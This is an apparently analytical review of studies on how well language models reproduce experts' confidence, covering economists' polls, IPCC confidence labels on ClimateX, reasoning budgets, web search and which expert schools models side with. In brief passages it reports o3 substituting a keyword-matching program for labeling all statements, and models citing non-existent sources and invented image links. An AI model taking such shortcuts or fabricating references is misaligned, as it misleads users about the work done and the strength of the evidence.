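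| | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 0.061 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| Grok 3 | 70.8% | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 0.128 | 0.253 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek V3 Chat | 68.1% | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.1% | 0.151 | 0.270 | 0.260 |
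| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.9% | 0.159 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| Grok 4 | 77.4% | 0.187 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 0.192 | 0.277 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5% | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.284 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 0.206 | 0.270 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 0.208 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.7% | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| Economists | 57.8% | 0.218 | 0.321 | 0.252 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 0.232 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
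| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.399 |

Only four models clearly scored better by varying their confidence than they would have by always repeating their average rating: Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a model's ratings have variance V and the slope from the previous test is b, varying them changes the Brier score by V(1 − 2b). Lower Brier scores are better, so varying the ratings helps only if the slope is above one half.

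GPT-5.2 has the lowest calibration error because its average confidence happens to be close to its match rate. Its ratings didn't help distinguish matches from misses, and it would have scored slightly better with a rating of 67% every time. Grok 4 ranks eighth by calibration error, although its ratings were much more informative. Grok 4.1's ratings were somewhat informative too, but they were nearly 39 points too high on average.

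GPT-5.2 can do better than this when questions have right answers. In Dai and Wang's tests, a randomly chosen correct answer from GPT-5.2 had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. Economics may be harder for it to judge, but the economists' most common vote may also be a poor guide to the right answer.

A low error on the economists' polls is also weak evidence of good calibration on real events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) scored models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the highest calibration error, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.120. Both the reasoning setting and the questions differ from Gürdal and Torul's, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

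### What counts as a correct answer?

All the calibration scores are based on counting an answer as correct when it matches the most common vote. Suppose 100 economists vote on whether a tariff will reduce employment, and 45 choose Agree, 35 Uncertain and 20 Disagree. Under this rule, 45 of them are correct and 55 are wrong, whatever the tariff later does to employment and even if all 100 had read the evidence perfectly.

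The economists' "accuracy" of 52.4% is therefore the average share of them who voted with the plurality. It measures how much they agreed with each other, and it could reach 100% only if every vote were unanimous. If all 100 economists in the example gave a confidence of 7, they would count as overconfident by 25 points under the rule. To get a perfect Brier score, the 45 who voted Agree would have to report complete certainty, and the other 55 would have to report no confidence in their own answers.

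Economists on a divided panel can't all match its overall answer, but a model gives only one answer to each question. If it answers Agree, the rule marks it correct, and it can in principle match the panel on every question. This difference alone makes it unreliable to compare the two calibration errors.

The rule can also penalize a model for describing the panel accurately. If a model answers Agree with 45% confidence because 45% of economists agree, it appears underconfident by 55 points. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed this with pairs of sentences that 100 people had labeled by how the second related to the first. They scored an ideal classifier that reproduced the human vote shares exactly. It picked the most common label every time, yet its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained model.

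Trying to improve such scores could make the problem worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which one group of cases had labels split 70 to 30. A standard method of adjusting a model's confidence reduced the error from 3.25% to 1.11% when they measured the error against the majority label. Against labels drawn from the actual split, the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the adjustment had made the model surer of the majority label in the ambiguous cases. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of error doesn't shrink as people disagree more. A model tuned to do well on Gürdal and Torul's measure might likewise become more certain on the questions that divide economists.

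Scoring models against the full vote shares would remove the penalty for reporting a split, but vote shares aren't probabilities of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes the condition they would have to meet. Among all questions where the votes split 60/20/10/10 over four options, the first option would have to be correct 60% of the time, the second 20%, and so on. Nobody can check this for most Clark Center propositions because they have no recorded outcome. Where Uncertain wins the vote, it's also hard to say what outcome would make it correct, since a tariff, for example, will either reduce employment or not.

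The ratings aren't probabilities. Dividing them by ten would turn the lowest rating into a 10% chance, and an "Agree, 3" would mean that Agree is probably the wrong answer. An economist who votes that way more likely means that she leans toward agreeing but has weak evidence. Uncertain votes make even less sense as probabilities, because their average confidence of 4.30 would become a 43% chance that being uncertain is right.

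None of this affects the findings on the spread of votes or the use of the scale, because neither requires an answer key. Grok 4.1 still responded weakly to disagreement, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave nearly the same rating every time. The slopes are also useful if readers take them to show whether a model's confidence predicts that it will side with the plurality.

Gürdal and Torul's claim that most models are better calibrated than economists does not hold up. They were surprised by it, and suggest that models do well on settled questions, which dominate the average, and badly on disputed ones. That may be true of the models, but it doesn't explain the economists' high calibration error. The economists' average confidence was only 5.4 points above their 52.4% accuracy, a smaller gap than for any model except GPT-5.2.

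The economists score badly mainly because they use the whole scale. If their confidence were unrelated to whether they sided with the plurality, the match rate would be about 52% in every band, and the calibration error would be the average distance between their ratings and 52%. With ratings as spread out as theirs, that distance is roughly 0.2, close to the actual error of 0.218. Their Brier score would have improved from 0.321 to 0.252 if they had all given a rating of 5.8 every time, which would have hidden the differences in confidence that the Clark Center asks them to report.

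### Why confident economists often miss the modal vote

Economists with moderate confidence sided with the plurality more often than those with the highest confidence. For the models as a group, Gürdal and Torul found instead that the match rate was flat or rose slightly with confidence. They also found that all 15 models were less likely to match an economist's vote when she was more confident than her colleagues on the same question. The chance of a match fell by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each extra point of her confidence.

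Gürdal and Torul call this the contrarian confidence effect. They think that economists who reject the consensus tend to be the most confident, and that models miss these votes because training steers the models toward the majority view.

But an economist can differ from the modal vote just by agreeing more strongly with the statement. If most of the panel votes Agree, a colleague who votes Strongly Agree counts as a dissenter, and economists who vote Strongly Agree are the most confident. The models almost never choose that option, so they miss nearly all of these votes. The options each model chooses may also explain why the effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.07 points) and smallest for Grok 4.1 (0.87 points). Claude often voted Uncertain, the option chosen by the least confident economists, and Grok hardly ever did.

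Outright opposition to the consensus is rare. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) merged the "strongly" options with the ordinary ones for the panel's first 80 questions. After that, 30% of responses differed from the most common one, and only 6% took the opposite side from the consensus. Gürdal and Torul's larger dataset keeps all five options separate, and nearly 48% of its votes differ from the most common answer. The two samples cover different years, but the contrast suggests that many of these differences are about how strongly to hold an opinion or whether to have one. In pstblog's data, 88% of the votes that differed from the median were one step away from it. Just 25 of about 7,000 votes were three steps away, although the economists who cast them were very sure, with an average confidence of 7.72.

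Confident economists seem somewhat more willing to oppose their colleagues. Gordon and Dahl estimated that economists who were one point more confident on other questions were 1.0 percentage point more likely to reject the consensus. But they were also 1.7 percentage points less likely to be uncertain, so overall they were at least as likely as others to side with the consensus. Much of the drop at high confidence in Gürdal and Torul's curve for economists might disappear if the "strongly" options were merged.

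Kozlowski and Van Gunten merged these options to keep extreme votes from being confused with high confidence, and they still found one group of questions where confidence and disagreement go together. They ranked questions by how closely each relates to the dispute between supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention. On the top fifth, the most ideological economists on both sides rated their confidence 1.2 points higher than the least ideological ones. When the panel voted on school vouchers, an economist who leaned toward free markets chose Strongly Agree and one who leaned toward intervention chose Disagree, both with a confidence of 10.

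## Do models reproduce climate scientists' levels of confidence?

Models identify the confidence labels removed from IPCC statements more accurately than chance or a few lay volunteers, but without web search they get about half wrong. Most models also choose labels that are too high on average, although the design of the main test may partly explain this.

The climate tests avoid a weakness of the economists' polls, where researchers had to treat the most common vote as the right answer. The IPCC states its confidence directly, so researchers can check whether a model reports it correctly.

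### Hiding the label

In the ClimateX test, Lacombe and colleagues removed the confidence label from IPCC sentences and asked language models to restore it. One sentence compares the rise in carbon dioxide and methane since 1750 with natural changes over the past 800,000 years. The researchers told each model that it was a knowledgeable climate science assistant, that the statement came from the IPCC's sixth assessment, and that climate scientists had rated their confidence in it as low, medium, high or very high. They then asked, "What is their confidence level?" The models could also reply that they didn't know, but did so on at most 4% of prompts.

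The IPCC had rated its confidence as low for 50 of the 300 test statements, medium for 100, high for 100 and very high for 50. In June 2023, GPT-4 chose the same label as the IPCC for 44.3% of the statements without seeing any examples, and for 47.0% after seeing four labeled examples, one for each level. In the same two conditions, GPT-3.5 scored 43.4% and 41.7%, and Cohere's Command-XL scored 31.0% and 32.0%. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2%.

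Always answering "high" would score 33.3%, because a third of the statements carry that label. This is a stricter baseline than random guessing, which would score 25%. Command-XL scored below 33.3%, and the volunteers scored barely above it.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much better at telling the IPCC's confidence levels apart on the first volume of the assessment, which covers physical science, than on the other two. Lacombe and colleagues measured this with a slope, which is how much a model's average rating rises when the IPCC's level rises by one step. The slope is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that can't tell the levels apart. Without examples, GPT-4's slope was 0.40 on the first volume and 0.20 on the later two, and GPT-3.5's was 0.37 and 0.18. GPT-3.5's knowledge cutoff was September 2021, after the first volume appeared but before the others did, so Lacombe and colleagues suspect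 that the models were recalling text they had seen.

The evidence for recall is weaker than the halved slopes suggest. The later volumes cover the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, and Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that these topics may be harder to judge from one sentence. Command-XL's slope also fell by more than half, from 0.14 to 0.06. The first volume came out in August 2021, so copies and commentary had only weeks to accumulate before GPT-3.5's cutoff.

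### Why low-confidence statements look overrated

Lacombe and colleagues report that all three models overestimated confidence in statements the IPCC had marked low or medium. Low is the bottom of the scale, so any error on a low statement is an overestimate, just as any error on a "very high" statement is an underestimate. A model with no knowledge of the climate would show the same pattern.

The table uses the 0-to-3 scale to compare two people who guess blindly with the volunteers and with two of the models. Both models had seen examples.

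| | Low (0) | Medium (1) | High (2) | Very high (3) | Slope | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "high" | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Guesses at random in the right proportions | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lay volunteers | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 0.17 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| Command-XL | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.55 | 0.26 | +0.68 |

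The random guesser overrates low statements by a level and a half and medium ones by half a level, but it has no overall tendency to overstate confidence because it underrates high and very high statements enough to cancel these errors out. GPT-4's errors were nearly as balanced, since it rated low statements 1.06 levels too high and very high statements 1.02 levels too low. Its main weakness was its shallow slope, meaning that it gave similar ratings to statements in which scientists have very different levels of confidence. Command-XL was overconfident overall, with ratings that averaged two-thirds of a level too high across the whole test.

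In its published scores, GPT-4 chose "medium" or "high" for 270 of the 300 statements, while the IPCC used those labels for 200. GPT-4 answered "very high" 24 times and "low" six times, although the IPCC had assigned 50 statements to each. It recognized five of the 50 low-confidence statements. A user who asked about one of the other 45 would have thought the science was firmer than it is, even though GPT-4 showed little bias overall.

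GPT-4 did rate other material "low". In a side test with simple factual claims, its ratings averaged 0.3 for false claims and 1.9 for true ones. It may therefore have interpreted "low confidence" as "probably false", although a statement with little evidence behind it can still sound plausible.

### How much have newer models improved?

The same researchers repeated the test with 14 models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The table shows some of their results, along with the constant guesser's.

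| | Labels restored | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on ClimateX | 53.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 42.4% | +0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.7% | +0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.44 |
| Always answers "high" | 33.3% | +0.50 |

Lacombe and colleagues describe this as a marked improvement since early 2023, measured from GPT-3.5's 39.7%. But GPT-4 had already reached 47.0% in 2023 when given examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got only five more of the 300 labels right. The margin of error on each score is nearly six percentage points. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), by researchers at Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four OpenAI models on ClimateX with and without examples. GPT-4.5-preview did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo,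 but no score exceeded 51.33%. Nobody seems to have published ClimateX results for the leading models of 2026.

The trained classifier is a small language model with 355 million parameters. Lacombe and colleagues trained it on the statements left over from the test. It had an advantage over the chatbots because they adjusted the mix of labels in its training data to match the test set. Still, its score suggests that a good deal about a statement's label can be predicted from its wording. OpenAI's o3 accidentally provided more direct evidence. It did not label all 300 statements when asked and, after repeated prompting, wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program answered "high" for "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". It got 40.7% right, more than the volunteers and only eight percentage points less than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

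Overall bias is a fairer measure of overconfidence than errors on the low-confidence statements, and it was positive for 13 of the 14 models. But a model's bias doesn't seem to be stable. GPT-3.5's was slightly negative in 2023 (-0.05) and clearly positive in 2025 (+0.23).

The mix of labels in the test may also make models look overconfident. The 300 statements average 1.5, exactly the middle of the scale, but climate assessments mostly publish conclusions that their authors are fairly sure of. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) collected 770 claims from a similar report, the US National Climate Assessment. The assessment's authors marked 22.3% of these very high, 53.9% high, 22.1% medium and 1.7% low, for an average of 1.97. Guessing at random on ClimateX in those proportions would give a bias of +0.47,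 larger than that of any of the 14 models. A model may match the confidence levels of climate assessments in general and still look overconfident on a test with many low-confidence statements.

A similar problem can make models look underconfident. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis would pass a direct test. The researchers knew the outcome of that test, so they could score the answers without relying on expert opinion. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, each giving the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But their probabilities were too low overall, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

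Igoe and colleagues deliberately made half of the hypotheses true. In real laboratories, most guesses about which drug affects which gene are probably wrong, so a model that starts out skeptical may have learned something accurate about biology. Telling the models to assume even odds at the start modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

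Guessing the same label every time scores even higher when one label is much more common than the others. Koneru and colleagues tested 19 open models on their 770 claims, where always answering "high" would have scored 53.9%. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B scored 52.9%, Qwen2.5-7B 50.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 31.8%. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2%, almost the same as always answering "high". Percentages from this test and ClimateX therefore can't be compared without knowing what a constant guess would score on each.

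### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

*Don't Think Twice!* mainly claims that models become worse at this task when they reason for longer. Lacombe and colleagues varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or word fragments) it can write to itself before answering.

| Thinking budget | ClimateX labels restored |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 tokens | 45.0% at the peak |
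| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (maximum) | 41.7% |

Compared with no thinking, Gemini's accuracy was slightly higher with a short thinking budget, lower with a medium one, and the same with the longest, so the results don't support a steady decline. Out of 300 statements, it got ten more right at its peak than with no thinking, and 18 fewer at its lowest point. Reporting the best and worst of many budgets also exaggerates the effect, since some scores will be unusually high or low by chance.

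The rise in overconfidence is more persuasive because it appeared on two datasets. On ClimateX, the model's average rating was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues ran the same test on judgments by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which sorts chemicals and other exposures into five groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". Across 1,053 exposures, the model's overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when they turned thinking on, and was still 62.2% at the maximum budget.

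The cancer list tests something slightly different from confidence in a statement. One of its groups is "not classifiable", meaning the evidence doesn't allow a verdict, and the group below it is for exposures that probably don't cause cancer. A model that wrongly moves a chemical up the list has overstated the hazard but not necessarily the experts' certainty, because they may be fairly sure that the chemical is harmless.

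Other studies found that reasoning helps. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) gave models the evidence behind IPCC conclusions and asked for the confidence level. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 66% and 65%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. These are different models, so the gap may have other causes. Igoe and colleagues controlled for this by running one open model, Qwen3, with and without thinking, and it did better with thinking.

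Part of the explanation may be that Lu and Igoe and colleagues gave the models evidence, while ClimateX provides a single sentence. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may add spurious or circular arguments, which could easily raise a model's confidence in a claim when it has nothing else to examine. But the lack of evidence can't fully explain the decline, because Lu's reasoning models beat GPT-4o by even more without the evidence. The decline may be specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model whose reasoning budget Lacombe and colleagues varied.

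### Web search and the printed label

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ClimateX from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right evidence and nearly always assign the correct confidence level once a search supplies it.

The models may have copied the confidence levels instead of weighing the evidence. The IPCC's reports are free online, and each test statement appears there followed by its confidence level in parentheses, so a search for the statement can return the label. That would also explain why the weaker Flash model did almost as well as Pro, since a better model should have less of an advantage at copying a label than at weighing evidence.

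Lu's experiment gives a rough idea of how well a model can infer a confidence level from evidence without seeing the label. Lu extracted 612 conclusions from the sixth assessment, along with the passages that led up to them (about 1,650 tokens on average), and masked the confidence level in each conclusion. The best model scored only 66%, even though it had three levels to choose from instead of four. IPCC authors had also already selected and interpreted the studies in these passages, so a model could pick up their opinion from their wording. If such passages get a model to 66%, a model that reaches 89% with search on a test with more options has probably found something more direct.

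Lu also tested whether the models were relying on memory by withholding the evidence and naming only the section of the report. Accuracy fell to 57% for DeepSeek-R1, 58% for o3-mini and 41% for GPT-4o. Lu takes the drops as a sign that the models had been using the evidence, which seems right. But about 55% of the conclusions were labelled "high", so without evidence the two reasoning models were hardly more accurate than if they had always answered "high", and GPT-4o was much less accurate. The reasoning models' correct answers were, however, spread more evenly over the three levels than always answering "high" would allow.

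Researchers could settle the question about search by blocking the IPCC's pages and copies of them, or by saving the pages that each search returned and checking them for the label. Testing models on a newly published assessment would help only if researchers ran the test before search engines indexed it.

If a user wants to know how sure the IPCC is, a model only needs to look up the IPCC's confidence label. But if the user asks about a claim that no panel has rated, such as one from a new study or one about a local flood risk, the model has to weigh the evidence itself. A score of 89.3% on published labels is weak evidence of how well it would do that.

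A model can still choose the wrong confidence level when the prompt includes the relevant evidence but the user disputes the assessment. Koneru and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user said that researchers disagreed with the assessment's confidence level. Without any evidence in the prompt, this line lowered Mistral-7B's score from 52.9% to 4.3%. The score rose to 38.1% when they added the assessment's description of the evidence, and to 58.6% when they also added the known gaps in the research and the assessment's explanation of its confidence level, which uses the same terms as the answer options. With the same full text, Gemma-3-12B scored 47.3%. Both models are small by current standards, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored higher, at 66.5%.

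### Ratings of climate impacts

In the test described in Tamang's *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, models from OpenAI's GPT family rated their confidence in statements about the impacts of climate change from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report, first directly and then in the role of a climate scientist. They were generally more confident than the IPCC, and the gap grew when they answered as a climate scientist. The study is the first part of a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, which also compares the models that overestimated with one that did not. Neither the thesis abstract nor Tamang's summary gives the size of the gap.

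Tamang concludes that the models exaggerate the impacts of climate change and "see hotter" than experts. The ratings support only the narrower conclusion that the models are overconfident. A model that assigns high confidence to a statement the IPCC marked medium confidence overstates the certainty of that statement, not the size of the impact. If the statement is that some harm will be small, excess confidence in it would understate the danger.

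The role instruction may also have affected results in the other climate tests, since the ClimateX prompt tells models that they are climate science assistants, and Koneru and colleagues told theirs that they were expert climate scientists. If the role makes models more confident, part of the positive bias on ClimateX may come from the prompt. In the study of religious and scientific beliefs, models that answered as participants came closer to the real participants' views on religion, whereas here the role took models further from the scientists they were supposed to imitate. The models may have been imitating the public image of climate scientists as people who warn about dangers, rather than the way climate scientists write in an assessment.

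Models could have learned that image from news coverage. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and ten US and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned toward the more severe end of the underlying technical summaries, and newspapers leaned further that way. The shift came mostly from stressing the larger impacts within a reported range, and less from dropping the uncertainty. News coverage could therefore better explain why models describe severe impacts than why they overstate confidence. The shift also makes it harder to choose a benchmark, because a model could match an IPCC summary and still sound more alarming than the technical chapters.

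### Longer answers and scientists' grading criteria

Most people ask a chatbot about climate change in their own words and get several paragraphs back with no confidence label. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, had people rate such answers on several qualities, including how well they conveyed uncertainty. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *CLINB*, built a larger benchmark from questions that users had asked a climate chatbot, with about 30 on each of six topics. Scientists actively debate the answers to 29% of these questions.

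To develop criteria specific to each question, Huebscher and colleagues collected several answers, most of which people had edited from drafts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had 40 academics and 17 climate educators say which of two answers was better and why, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned these comments into draft criteria. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC or US assessments, then corrected the drafts. One fault they found was overconfidence, which Huebscher and colleagues attribute to the over-representation of positive findings in the published literature. This over-representation is another plausible source of the models' bias, and it would affect even a model trained only on scientific papers.

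Six models then answered the questions without web search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers using the scientists' criteria. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest. By the judge's ratings, GPT-5 would beat the best human-edited answer about three times in four. By the 40 academics' ratings, it would win only about one time in three. Huebscher and colleagues think that the academics had grown used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts and disliked GPT-5's terse answers. When the senior scientists regraded 72 of the disputed comparisons, they tended to agree with the automated judge, but the margins of error were too wide to settle the matter. Claude Opus 4.1 placed first or second with all three sets of graders.

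Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed people with doctoral-level training in climate knowledge. Those models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which restored fewer than half of the labels on ClimateX. A model may answer questions about climate science well and still estimate scientists' confidence poorly, but the task may also be too hard for anyone. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that even climate scientists might do poorly if they saw only the sentence. No one has tested climate scientists on ClimateX, so the three volunteers are still its only human benchmark.

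Between 10% and 25% of the sources the models cited did not exist, depending on the model, and o3 had the highest rate. When Huebscher and colleagues required images, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links. An invented reference makes a claim look better supported than it is. A model can therefore mislead readers about the strength of the evidence without stating a confidence level, and ClimateX cannot detect this.

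## Which experts do models side with when experts differ?

Models mostly side with the largest group of experts. The evidence that they also favor a particular school or discipline is weak, because the measured tilts are small or depend heavily on the method. Models seem more likely than experts as a group to take a definite position on disputed questions.

### ChatGPT and the climate policy researchers

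Economists, engineers, political scientists and sociologists study climate policy, and they disagree about which policies matter most. In *A Global Survey of Scientific Consensus and Controversy*, Drews, Savin and van den Bergh (2024) surveyed 789 scientists who had published on the subject. The researchers emailed about 15,000 authors in late 2021, and 5.2% completed the survey. Respondents rated six kinds of policy, including direct regulation, carbon taxes and cap-and-trade, in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits. They also judged ten statements about carbon pricing, which covers both carbon taxes and cap-and-trade.

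In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) put the same questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in December 2023. They asked all the questions in a single session, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

Salekpay and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten statements. In one of the clearer matches, 80% of the experts agreed at least partly that prices influence most consumers more than environmental concerns do, and ChatGPT gave this statement the highest rating. Three of the eight matches are looser because ChatGPT gave a middle rating. For example, about half of the experts questioned the claim that carbon pricing can't bring about the major changes needed for zero emissions. ChatGPT rated that claim 3 out of 5, which it labeled "neutral/agree", and the researchers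 counted this as a match.

The experts' answers were spread out on the other two statements, but ChatGPT took a side on both. It agreed that carbon pricing reduces the information regulators need. It disagreed that carbon pricing works worse than other policies when people and firms don't make rational choices, a statement on which 42% of the experts were neutral or said they didn't know. A single answer always looks more definite than a panel's distribution, but ChatGPT could have answered "don't know" and didn't for any of the ten statements.

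A newer model behaved similarly on a different subject. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with a panel of education experts (apparently 17, judging from the published percentages). When asked whether an AI tutor should actively pass on values or stay neutral, 53% of the experts considered both approaches important, 29% preferred passing on values and 18% preferred neutrality. GPT-5.1 took a consistent position instead of reflecting this ambivalence.

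However, ChatGPT was less decisive than the climate experts in setting priorities. The survey asked how important it is that a climate policy be effective, efficient, fair and politically feasible. ChatGPT rated all four criteria "extremely important". Only 52 of the experts (6.5%) did the same, while 260 gave the top rating to just one criterion. As a group, the experts rated effectiveness well above the other criteria and efficiency lowest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT later in the same session to name and rate the main criteria itself, it lowered feasibility to "very important".

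Being in a 6.5% minority doesn't make ChatGPT wrong, because no study can establish how much fairness should count against cost. But its answer is of little use to a government that has to trade one off against the other.

### Was ChatGPT closer to the evidence than the experts?

Salekpay and colleagues thought that ChatGPT was right and the average expert wrong on several points. ChatGPT rated cap-and-trade as highly effective, while the experts rated it as moderately effective, and the researchers agreed with ChatGPT because of how such systems have performed in practice. They also agreed with its low ratings for the efficiency of direct regulation and of subsidies for adopting clean technology. ChatGPT rated information campaigns and ecolabels as only "somewhat important" (2 out of 5, against the experts' 3.7), and the researchers suggested that this might reflect studies showing that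 these measures have little effect.

The researchers didn't always agree with ChatGPT. It listed the difficulty of setting the correct carbon price as a main weakness of carbon pricing, but they pointed out that a government can raise a carbon tax until emissions fall far enough. They were also surprised that ChatGPT rated cap-and-trade as less important overall than a carbon tax, even though it had scored cap-and-trade at least as high on each of the four criteria.

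All these verdicts depend on how the researchers read the evidence, and the researchers were not neutral. Van den Bergh had taken part in a published debate about carbon pricing that partly inspired the ten statements. He and his colleagues may well be right about cap-and-trade, but a sociologist who doubts carbon pricing might have scored the same answers differently. A fairer test would score ChatGPT's replies against systematic reviews chosen before anyone had seen the replies.

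The researchers also asked ChatGPT which disciplines its answers drew on. Its response listed environmental economics first for four of the six policies. This is weak evidence about its sources, because a language model can't inspect its training data and may just list the fields people usually associate with a subject.

### Laureates, Americans and Chicago economists

The economists' polls allow a more direct test because the Clark Center publishes each economist's vote by name. Gürdal and Torul checked whether each model's answer matched each panelist's vote, then compared panelists who had answered the same question. For example, if a model answers Agree to the 2023 question about AI and growth, it matches the 18 economists who voted Agree and no others. If Nobel laureates are more common among those 18 than among the rest, the model is closer to the laureates on that question. Averaging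 these comparisons over all the questions shows which group the model is closer to overall. Because each comparison is within a single question, a group can't look closer to the models just because it was asked easier questions.

Gürdal and Torul also compared economists from the "freshwater" tradition, which is more market-oriented, and the "saltwater" tradition, which is more open to government intervention. They counted Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. The table shows how many percentage points more often each flagship model matched these economists than it matched non-laureate panelists outside both groups.

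| | Nobel laureates | Saltwater | Freshwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A two-point tilt means one extra match in 50 votes. Gürdal and Torul call the pattern in the last column a "Freshwater Bias", but all five models also matched saltwater economists more often than the comparison group, although Grok 4.1's half-point figure could easily be chance. A preference for one school would show up as a difference between the two columns. That difference is zero or slightly negative for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Judging by the published standard errors, only Claude's difference is clearly too large to be chance. The freshwater figure was larger for ten of the 15 models, and coin tosses would favor freshwater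 at least that strongly about 15% of the time.

The tilt toward laureates is more consistent. It was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, with estimates from 0.7 to 3.0 points. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the training data give extra weight to the profession's most prominent members. The tilt could also arise if laureates vote with the plurality slightly more often than their colleagues. Any model that predicts the plurality well would then match laureates more often, even if their names never appeared in its training data. Running the same comparison with the panel's modal vote in place of the model's would show whether this explains the whole tilt.

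Abstentions could also produce a tilt this small. The comparison includes them, and a model can't match an economist who didn't vote. If laureates abstained four percentage points less often than others, and models matched about half of the votes, the difference in abstentions alone would create a two-point tilt.

All 15 models also matched panelists in the US more often than those in Europe. The gap was 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.0 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Gürdal and Torul attribute it to the amount of American economic commentary in the training data. But by their count, only one of the 885 questions went to both panels. If so, the gap compares answers to different questions, and the European panel's questions may have been harder to predict. A better comparison would use only identically worded propositions that both panels answered.

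Experiments can test for deference to prestige more directly by changing only how eminent an expert sounds. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions on which an expert disagreed with the model's first answer. When the first answer was yes, greater prestige raised the revision rate by 9.9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it by 4.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These older models responded differently to prestige, whereas all five flagship models tilted toward laureates in the polls.

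### Simulated economists

Gürdal and Torul got the opposite result when they looked at the models' reasoning instead of their votes. They placed each model's short explanation of its vote on the five-point scale by comparing it with sample justifications. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five samples for every question, one for each option from Strongly Disagree to Strongly Agree, then measured how similar each explanation was to each sample using software that represents a text as a list of numbers.

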